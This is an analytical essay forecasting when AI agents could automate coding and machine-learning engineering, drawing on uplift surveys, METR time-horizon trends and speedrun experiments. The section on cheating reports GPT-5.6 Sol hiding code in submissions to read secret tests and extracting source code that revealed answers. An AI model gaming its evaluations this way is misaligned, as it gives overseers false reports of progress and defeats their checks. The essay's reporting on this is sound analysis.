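Another method uses revenue. The leading lab's annual revenue has risen tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The group extends this relationship and guesses how much a lab would be earning when it first had an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it depends on prices and competition as well as capability. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that much of the revenue in 2026 comes from corporate pilot projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers, so it could keep growing even if the models stopped improving.

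The group gives the most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo wanted to use it in December 2025 but lacked the data. He finds it easier to estimate how much uplift AI must provide before human coders are no longer needed than how long a task it must be able to complete. Growth in uplift also looks closer to a plain exponential, so the argument about the shape of the curve matters less.

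Another reader asked why speeding up engineers should show that AI can work alone. If the AI cannot plan the work, output falls to zero when the engineer leaves, however large the speed-up was. The group answered that AI is gradually taking on more of the job, so a growing speed-up is a reasonable sign of how close it is to doing everything. Both sides agree that the speed-up is a proxy, and it would be misleading if the last few tasks proved much harder than the rest.

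All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo a little more confident. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three. The group admits it may have leaned towards values that confirmed its existing views, although it mostly avoided looking at the results while choosing the inputs.

### Working through the uplift model

The full model has many parts, but the group also offers a simple version with three inputs. Uplift is 1 when AI gives no help, so the part that AI adds is uplift minus 1. The simple version assumes that this added part keeps doubling at a steady rate:

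months to Automated Coder = d × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

Here d is the doubling time in months, U_now is today's uplift, and U_AC is the uplift at which a lab would have an Automated Coder. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimates were 2x for current uplift, 5 months for the doubling time and 20x for the required uplift. The uplift in excess of 1x therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19), or about 4.2, doublings. At 5 months each, they take about 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

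| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling time | Uplift required | Months to wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 3.5 months | 20x | 9 | May 2027 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 | November 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 | May 2028 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 | May 2029 |
| 1.04x | 5 months | 20x | 44 | April 2030 |

The required uplift is a guess, but it has little effect on the forecast. Raising it from 20x to 32x, the median value in the full model, delays the forecast by less than four months. The doubling time matters more because the time needed to reach the required uplift is proportional to it. If the doubling time were ten months instead of five, Kokotajlo's estimate would move from 2028 to early 2030.

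The full model gave an earlier median of October 2027, partly because its doubling time shrinks as AI automates a larger share of coding. AI-assisted research also makes effective compute grow faster.

### How much faster do engineers work with AI?

The estimated doubling time comes largely from surveys of Anthropic staff. In September 2025, about 30 of the heaviest users of the company's coding tool gave a median estimate of 1.25x for the uplift from Claude Sonnet 4.5. In April 2026, the geometric mean of the estimates for Claude Mythos Preview was 4x. The uplift above 1x therefore grew 12-fold in seven months, from 0.25 to 3. That is 3.6 doublings, or about one every two months.

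AI Futures Project lengthens this to 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was well above Anthropic's long-term capability trend, so the survey measured an unusually large jump. Kokotajlo uses five months, partly because he defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, who have the impression that uplift grows more slowly. Two surveys are weak evidence for a trend, especially when one figure is a median among selected heavy users and the other is a geometric mean.

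Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but this would not affect the doubling time if they always exaggerated the gain by the same factor. If the true gain above 1x were a third of what they reported both times, uplift would have gone from 1.08x to 2x, and the gain would still have grown 12-fold. The trend would be misleading if staff had started to exaggerate more as the agents became more impressive, and the surveys cannot rule that out.

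METR (2026) criticised an earlier use of such a survey in its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. METR thought the results provided little evidence about the level of risk, given the sample size, the framing and coarseness of the questions, and the difficulty of judging this kind of thing accurately.

METR's own experiments gave much lower numbers. In 2025 it found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly with AI, even though they felt faster. A later round measured a speed-up of 1.04x to 1.2x. But many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. These are probably the people it helps most, and METR thinks their refusals probably made the measured speed-up too low. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's other concerns, which were a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour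 and unreliable timings for developers who ran several agents at once. To improve its measurements, METR (2026) suggests shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay.

Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound. Even that figure puts the Automated Coder in 2030 if the part above 1x doubles every five months. A low starting point delays the date less than one might expect, and the larger uncertainty is whether the doubling continues.

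Part of the disagreement between surveys and experiments comes from what people mean by uplift. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked how much faster they worked with AI and how much more value they created. *METR's latest AI survey says developers feel faster, but value is murkier* (2026) reports median answers of about 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value. The two can differ when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build an interactive dashboard that would have taken a long time by hand. The speed-up is huge, but the researcher might never have bothered to build the dashboard without AI.

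Counting code has a similar problem. Anthropic said that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that if each line is as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the assumptions. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), a digest of AI news, cites a study that found coding agents produced more code but not more finished software, because people could not review the code fast enough. An uplift of around 2x at the best lab seems a sensible estimate, but 1.5x or 3x would fit the evidence about as well.

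### How *AI 2027* compares with events

The group also checks its dates by comparing the 2025 scenario with what has happened since. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gives an estimated pace for each numerical prediction, where 100% means that events are on schedule. The overall figure was about 65% in February 2026 and about 75% by July. The August update gives a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures included and the averaging method. Kokotajlo estimates that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at a pace of 75%, or in early 2028 at 60%.

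A critic on the blog Second Thoughts pointed out that, by the group's own estimate, uplift was at only 17% of the predicted level. The 65% average owed more to benchmark scores and data centre construction, which are weaker evidence of what AI can do in practice. The group replied that the leading labs' revenue had since overtaken the scenario. It also explains that uplift looks so far behind partly because the group has lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. This is a reasonable explanation, but it means the scenario started too high on the measure that matters most for automating coding.

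### The November 2026 update

That measure now looks very different because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the results. Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, measured on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

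Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. The extra 0.7 comes from taking four fifths of the rise from 1 to 1.9. Speeding up overall progress this much is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive, since progress also depends on compute. The estimate puts AI's contribution five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, gave less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November.

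The update forecasts the Superhuman AI Researcher, which the group describes as roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Such a system would do the coding as well, so full automation of coding should come no later. Several rough methods give similar dates:

- Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gives July or September 2027.
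- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated gives late 2027.
- Extending staff reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028.
- Keeping only those runs of the August model that match the 1.7x estimate gives a median of February 2027, or somewhat later if the runs must also show a much smaller effect in May 2026.

The main weakness is the evidence from METR. Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers. METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when it includes models from every developer. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. FutureSearch and Greenblatt had expected AI to do best on such tasks, so fast progress on them does not show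 how soon AI can handle the rest of a lab's work.

The share due to AI is even harder to estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that a likely cause is compute for experiments, which is separate from training compute. A lab that can run many more experiments will find improvements faster even if its agents are no better. If Tadepalli is right, AI is contributing less than 1.7x and the November dates are too early.

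However, Anthropic's own figures roughly support METR's. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research by less than a factor of two. In the private version of the same report, Anthropic put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a value of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

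Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agrees with the direction of the update but puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. His estimate seems safer, because the forecasters revised their dates less than three months after publishing a model that gave almost no chance of the acceleration they now believe in, and they have not settled on what was wrong with it. Still, an Automated Coder can arrive before AI has good research taste, so someone who doubts the 2027 date for research could reasonably expect an Automated Coder by the end of 2028.

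### A lab's milestone and a small team

The Automated Coder is measured against the leading lab's own engineers, who are among the best in the world and know its code well. A small team would give up far less human coding by relying on agents, so it could prefer them to engineers much sooner. Mirendil's project has arguably reached that point already.

The price of running the agents matters more to a small team than to a lab. Suppose a lab with 500 research engineers develops a superhuman coder and sells access at cost. A team with 1/500 of the lab's compute budget could use 5% of it to run 30 agents, each 30 times as fast as the lab's best engineer. Together they would do as much coding as 900 such engineers, which is probably more than the team could use with its remaining compute for experiments.

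An Automated Coder comes with no such guarantee, because running one might take a large share of a lab's compute. The 2025 forecasters' estimates of how long it would take to make agents fast and cheap enough roughly indicate the delay. Lifland's median was about seven months of progress at the 2024 rate, with an 80% range of one month to four years. The forecasters' median for the gap between a lab having a model and the public getting it was shorter, at 1.2 months, although a lab that feared helping its competitors could keep the model to itself for much longer.

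Lifland and colleagues hope the labs will move more slowly than the forecasts assume, and they call for a pause or a much slower pace. Brinsa reports that in September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also urged the industry to slow down. A slowdown at the leading labs would delay the agents that small teams rely on, but it would also hold back the frontier those teams are trying to reach.

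## What does the trend in task length imply for machine-learning engineering?

A small team that relies on agents needs to know how large a task an agent can complete, and METR's time horizon is the best available measure of that. If the recent trend continues, by around June 2027 AI will succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert a month, and by around September 2028 it will do so on tasks that take a year. Those dates apply to clearly specified tasks that a program can score. Much of the engineering in a training project fits that description, but agents seem to do far worse on the everyday work inside the labs.

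### How METR measures a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed rating an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete. Agents often had the skills for each single step but struggled to string many steps together, as METR (2025) explained when it announced the paper. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the current procedure:

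1. METR assembles tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that scores the result.
2. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
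3. It runs the AI six times on each task, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. It fits a curve that predicts the AI's chance of success from the task's length.
5. It finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

For most of 2026, METR used a suite of 228 tasks. One is to train a classifier, which takes a person about 45 minutes. Another is to train an image model that withstands deliberately misleading inputs, which takes about four hours, according to The Decoder, a technology news site.

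The curve in step 4 is a logistic regression:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the chance of success and t is the time a human takes to do the task. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the time horizon is 2^(α/β).

The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI runs. When agents complete a task, they are usually several times faster than people.

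### How fast the horizon has grown

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The doubling time has since shortened. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) put it at about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026 and corrected a statistical mistake in March. The corrected figures give a doubling time of about 129 days for recent models.

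| Model | METR published its estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | At least 16 hours, no precise figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counts cheating |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

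Even people who study the trend closely have underestimated it. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, gave a median forecast that the longest time horizon of any AI model would be 24 hours at the end of the year. In March, Cotra (2026) withdrew that forecast as much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. Cotra did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, since its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

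The interval is so wide because METR was running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to reach that range. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* (2026) estimates the model's horizon at 87 hours from its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This estimate assumes that the earlier relationship between the index and the horizon still holds in a range where nobody has been able to check it.

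In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results from an enlarged suite with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, gives the new doubling time as roughly 3.6 months.

### A work-month, a work-year and a team's project

Claude Opus 4.6 is a convenient starting point for an extrapolation because the old suite could still more or less measure it. The waiting time is

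time = d × log₂(target length / 12 hours)

where d is the doubling time. A work-month of 167 hours is about 14 times as long as 12 hours, which takes 3.8 doublings. At 129 days each, they take 490 days from February 2026.

| Length of task | Doublings needed | At 129 days each | At seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work-month (167 hours) | 3.8 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| Work-year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | September 2028 | May 2030 |
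| 20 work-years (40,000 hours) | 11.7 | March 2030 | December 2032 |

The faster trend has been accurate so far. It predicts a 40-hour horizon in September 2026, which fits the estimate of about a work week for GPT-6 Astra. On the seven-month trend, models would not have reached a work week until early 2027. A projection from 40 hours in November 2026, using the newer doubling time of 3.6 months, gives similar dates for the work-month (about July 2027) and the work-year (about July 2028).

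As with coding uplift, an error in the starting point has a limited effect, because each factor of two in the error moves the dates by only one doubling time. If the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, the trend would reach tasks of one work-month in November 2027 instead of June.

The last row of the table, 20 work-years, is roughly the labour of a 20-person lab over a year. But one 40,000-hour task is very different from a year-long project by 20 people, so the row doesn't give the date when an AI could replace such a lab. METR counts something as one task only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so solving a thousand one-hour mathematics problems is a one-hour task done a thousand times. A 40,000-hour task in this sense would be closer to one person's work over 20 years, with each step depending on what that person had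 learned from the earlier ones.

A team splits a project of 20 work-years into pieces to finish it sooner. In a pretraining project, one engineer can write the code that removes duplicate documents while another writes kernels. If no piece takes more than a month, an agent with a one-month horizon could attempt all of them, and copies of it could work in parallel. By this reasoning, agents could do most of a small lab's engineering in 2027 or 2028, well before the table's date for 20 work-years.

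But splitting up the work also creates new work, because someone has to choose the pieces, notice when two of them don't fit together and change the plan after a bad result. Most human projects that last months involve this sort of collaboration, and METR's original suite has no tasks that test it, as one of the method's main creators points out in a note published by METR (2026). According to the same note, the metric gives no right answer to whether an AI with a three-year horizon could do a person's job independently or would still need a manager's feedback.

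Mirendil's project took three and a half months, in a year when the 129-day trend put the best time horizons between half a day and a little over a week. The agents did not need a horizon close to the length of the project, because a person kept dividing the work and judging the results.

### How well METR's tasks represent machine-learning engineering

The suite is closer to a small team's needs than most benchmarks because it includes machine-learning tasks, and the newest models do well on this kind of work. METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5.2 before release and judged it a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, mainly because of its performance on a task to speed up the training of a small language model. METR still thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

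The tasks are also self-contained, and the people whom METR times don't already know the code. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be faster, so the horizon is a poor guide to work inside a lab with years of accumulated code. It may be a better guide for a new team that starts from an empty repository, at least until its code becomes large and complicated.

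**Reliability.** A team that hands a month of work to a model would want better than even odds of success. At 80% success, the left side of the logistic equation is log 4, or 1.39, so the 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon by a factor of 2^(1.39/β). If β were 0.6, this factor would be five, and a model with a 12-hour horizon at 50% would have a 2.4-hour horizon at 80%. Every date in the table would then be later by 2.3 doublings, or about ten months on the fast trend. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates, so the delay should stay roughly constant.

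Retrying a failed task helps less than one might expect, because a model tends to get the same result each time. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 26 models and found the same pattern. A model's repeated attempts at a task all had the same outcome 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if each attempt had been independent. This consistency is partly useful to a small team, which can learn which kinds of task its agents fail at and give those to a person.

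Some work must be done correctly almost every time. A subtle mistake in the data pipeline can spoil a training run that costs millions of dollars, and it may go unnoticed until the run is over. METR's note says that some such tasks need a success rate of at least 98% before they are worth automating. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks at each length, almost none of them faulty, and no such benchmark exists.

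Nguyen and Fithian report that METR could not get a valid measurement of how long humans take on 29% of the 228 tasks, and used an expert's estimate instead. Most of the longer tasks have no measured time, according to METR's note, and these tasks matter most for an extrapolation. If the estimates are systematically too long or too short, METR could have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

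*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), tested how much these errors matter. Allowing for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. An error as large as the usual difference in speed between two people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. On the fast trend, a factor of 2.3 moves the forecasts by only about five months, so errors in the human times are not a strong reason to reject them. The analysis could not rule out that METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make the times for hard tasks too short compared with those for easy tasks, and the doubling time would be wrong too.

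**Cheating.** GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what was in the secret tests. In another it extracted source code that gave away the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated its horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
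|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | None given |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The highest is at least 24 times the lowest, a gap equal to about 19 months of progress at 129 days per doubling. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which probably understates what the model could have done honestly. But this is the sensible choice for judging whether an agent can be trusted with a training project, because an agent that gets around its tests there will report progress while the model it is training gets no better.

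A lot of machine-learning engineering has no test that settles whether it was done well. Code can pass every test and still be too poorly organised for anyone to build on. METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

The November update included tasks that depend on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its researchers score the results. The researchers found none of them useful. This failure is directly relevant because designing evaluations is part of building a frontier model. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical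 arguments, which is less relevant to engineering.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) makes the most direct comparison with real work, using data from inside Google and from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how coding agents affect the company's research. Naam calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data are 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. If both kinds of horizon doubled every 129 days, real work would trail the benchmark by a little under two years. The work-month horizon projected for June 2027 would then arrive in real work in spring 2029. Naam argues that the true delay is longer, because between June and October OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolation.

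Some of the difference behind these ratios may come from Naam's method, which converts Epoch Capabilities Index scores into horizons to get the benchmark figures. Critics also objected that some of the real tasks may have been impossible. If a fifth of them were, even a perfect agent could barely reach an 80% success rate at any task length. Still, a factor of 33 is too large to dismiss, and it is consistent with METR's own results on messy work, so the extrapolated dates are best read as applying to the tidy part of the job.

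### Should the trend bend upward?

The calculations so far assume that every doubling takes equally long. Kwa and colleagues compared several curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, and an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would reach infinity at a fixed date. Growth has become faster since then, but that could mean a switch to a shorter constant doubling time rather than a doubling time that keeps shrinking.

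Whether the doubling time stays constant or shrinks matters much more for long tasks than for short ones. If the first doubling after Claude Opus 4.6 takes 129 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon reaches one work-month in April 2027 instead of June 2027. It reaches one work-year in January 2028 instead of September 2028, and 20 work-years in August 2028 instead of March 2030. It becomes infinite a year after that. According to METR's note, changing this one setting in AI Futures Project's model can move the forecast for the first Automated Coder anywhere from 2028 to 2050.

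One argument for an upward bend in the trend is that AI now speeds up its own development. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. Better algorithms account for only part of that improvement, so algorithmic progress must be perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so their labour must have sped up by more than that. In a simple model where labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour is the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the figure to about ten because the easy improvements run out sooner when research goes faster. If better models keep increasing the speed-up, each doubling of the time horizon should take less time than the one before.

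The horizon data do not yet clearly show this acceleration. If the time horizon had sped up as much as METR's measure of Anthropic's progress, its doubling time would have fallen from 129 days to about 68. The November figure is about 110 days, but it covers models from several companies and probably averages over a longer period, so it could hide a recent acceleration at one lab. Epoch AI also found that the acceleration since the first reasoning models is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can easily check answers and use them for training. Acceleration that comes from this kind of training might never extend to the messier parts of machine-learning engineering.

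Part of the dispute is about units. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no measure of AI capability has a scale on which each step is an equal improvement, so whether progress is "exponential" has no definite answer. For example, Nguyen and Fithian found that in METR's data, tasks that take a person two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of three minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

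Nobody knows whether difficulty also stays nearly flat between month-long and year-long tasks. If it does, a small improvement in the models could quickly extend the horizon from a month to a year. If difficulty instead rises steeply, perhaps because long projects require an agent to learn things that aren't written down, the trend could slow even while the models keep improving at the same rate.

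### Does any finite horizon amount to full automation?

AI Futures Project makes a good argument, which METR accepts in its note, that the horizon must eventually become infinite. The argument implies that people can still do some long task better than an AI whose horizon is finite. But forecasters who need a horizon length for full automation of coding have to choose a finite one, and they disagree widely about which.

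An AI's time horizon alone would not show how much of a lab's work it could automate. An AI could complete every task in METR's original suite, and so have no measurable limit, but still be unable to design an evaluation that a researcher finds useful. A lab might also automate all its coding with agents that have a horizon of only a few months, if it could split the work into small enough pieces and check each one. Doubling the horizon does not halve the human labour either. METR's note says that an AI that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each failure takes a person longer to fix.

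Time horizons measure human labour and leave out the cost of the agents and their experiments. The expenditure horizon is a better measure for a team that has to pay for both. It is the budget above which a person would improve a system more than an agent would with the same money.

A team that keeps a few experts can manage without full automation if its agents' horizon is long enough for the pieces the experts can divide the project into, and if it has a way to catch the pieces that fail. For a fixed-level match, where published work already shows what to build and how to test it, a horizon of a week to a month may well be enough, and the best public models are now at the lower end of that range. To match the current frontier, the team would also have to make choices that no one has published, and the trend in task length gives very little evidence about when agents will be able to make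 them.

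## How well do AI agents do machine-learning research now?

The best agents now match or beat experts at improving a small model when a program can score each attempt within minutes. They do much worse when they have to invent a method or work out what counts as progress.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

The most closely studied test is a public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun. Entrants compete to train a language model with 124 million parameters on eight H100 chips in the least time, stopping when its loss on held-out web text falls to 3.28. Each record is a faster version of the same training code. Between May 2024 and April 2026, entrants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes.

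In April 2026, METR sorted the first 77 records by how obvious each idea was. Shallow ideas include changing a setting or switching to a newer library, and moderate ones adapt a known technique in a way that takes expertise. Together the records made training 31 times as fast. Shallow and moderate ideas contributed a factor of about 21, and deep ideas and breakthroughs contributed the remaining factor of about 1.5.

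METR also sorted the records by where the idea came from. Techniques that entrants imported unchanged from papers or libraries made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted techniques made it a further 3.0 times as fast, and inventions a further 1.6 times. Borrowing therefore accounted for most of the speedup, but its contribution came early. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. A team that is catching up can borrow for a long time, unlike a lab at the frontier, which has already used most of the available techniques.

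Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person, and none of them was deep. METR draws no strong conclusion from this, because four recent human records picked at random might not be deep either.

### What the same money buys from people and from agents

METR made a more direct comparison in July 2026, when it introduced the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people catch up with an agent at improving the training code. As spending increases, the agent's improvement rises quickly at first and then flattens, while human improvement rises roughly in a straight line and eventually matches it.

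To draw the human line, METR interviewed two prolific contributors. They estimated that six of their records took 142 hours and improved the speed by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the effort behind every record. After a correction for the model's tendency to guess too low, this gave about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500. The horizon X is then the budget at which

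agent's gain in per cent = X / $2,500

METR ran six models on record 78, with a budget of up to $10,000 per model for chips and model usage. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 reported gains that turned out to be noise when METR re-ran their code many times, so their horizon was zero. The other four had horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5's was $2,300, and Claude Opus 4.8's was the highest at $3,300. Opus 4.8's final code was about 1.5% faster than the record it started from. At METR's rate, a person with $10,000 would have gained about 4%.

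METR compares the flattening to picking apples. An agent quickly picks the apples within reach, so running it a second time doesn't double the harvest. GPT-5.5 produced around 650 variants of the code, most of them small changes to a few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted about 70% of the two best models' ideas, but thought such tuning would be less useful for other models. In one exception, which the maintainer liked best, GPT-5.5 measured where the time went in each training step and rebuilt the part that loads the data.

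The dollar figures are uncertain. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon of Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR probably underestimates the human cost, because it leaves out most of the time that contributors spend thinking and talking about ideas (one estimated about 500 hours over the year). The agents also wasted money on experiments, which made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs. METR expects that a more economical setup would save money without producing many more improvements, so the flattening is more certain than the point where the lines cross.

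### Agents that run for days

The results of a much larger experiment a month later look far better for the agents. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* describes 153 runs by 18 models on a newer version of the contest, the optimiser speedrun. Prime Intellect, which sells compute and training services, gave each run eight H200 chips (newer than the H100) for up to about eight days.

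*The era of (auto) research* (Bakouch, 2026) explains that entrants in this version may change only the optimiser and related settings, not the model's architecture, and that the contest counts training steps instead of minutes. A method that needs fewer steps counts as an improvement even if each step takes longer, so the contest rewards finding a good method more than making the code fast.

The agents started from a version that needs 3,290 steps. The best human entry, which the contest had not yet accepted, claimed 2,600. Prime Intellect scores each agent by how much of this gap it closed:

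share closed = (3,290 − agent's steps) / (3,290 − 2,600)

Claude Fable 5 reached 2,726 steps, which is 564/690, or 81.7%. The full results are in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*.

| Model | Fewest steps | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 2,726 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2,920 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
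| Kimi K3 | 2,930 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,018 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,042 | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GLM 5.2 | 3,150 | 13% | 20% | 1.8 days |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 12% | 12% | 1.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Claude Opus 4.8 took part in both experiments, so comparing its results helps explain why they seem to disagree. It cut the number of steps by about 8% in Prime Intellect's contest, but training time by only 1.5% in METR's experiment. The main reason is probably that METR's agents had to improve code that people had already improved 78 times, while Prime Intellect's started from a tuned baseline in a contest that was a few months old, where many known techniques had not yet been applied.

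The newer models also made a difference. Fable 5, which METR did not test, did twice as well as Opus 4.8, although it ran almost three times as long and made half of its progress after the first day. A larger budget is a less likely explanation. Running eight chips for 8.7 days costs a little over $4,000 (about 1,700 chip-hours at $2.50 an hour), plus the charge for using the model, and METR's budget of $10,000 was of the same order of magnitude.

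The two scores also measure different things. METR compares the agent with a person who has the same budget, while Prime Intellect compares it with the best that people had managed so far, at unknown cost. Closing 82% of that gap therefore doesn't show that Fable 5 achieves more per dollar than a researcher. The 82% is also a best result, because Prime Intellect started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising after about a day. At that point, two runs of the same model typically differed by 54 steps, or 8% of the gap, so the order of models with similar scores means little.

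People have kept improving too. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) reports that in May two agents used about 14,000 chip-hours to beat the human record of 2,990 steps. Claude Opus 4.7 got down to 2,930 steps. By August, people claimed to have reached 2,600.

Agents have still improved rapidly since 2025. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tested whether agents could reproduce known records from the original contest, and the best models of the time struggled even with detailed hints.

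### What separates a good agent from a bad one

The agents in Prime Intellect's experiment mostly found the same ideas, but the stronger agents gained more from them by running better experiments. This skill is part of research taste, and it depends mainly on how an agent treats noise. Training the same model twice with different random numbers ("seeds") gives slightly different losses, so a small improvement may be luck.

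Weaker agents abandoned a family of ideas after one bad run, or treated a crash in their own code as proof that the idea was wrong. Grok 4.5 twice discarded a useful technique because of bugs in its own code. Stronger agents repeated experiments with borderline results and retried failed ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. When Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, it tried pairs of changes that each made results worse alone, and some of the pairs helped.

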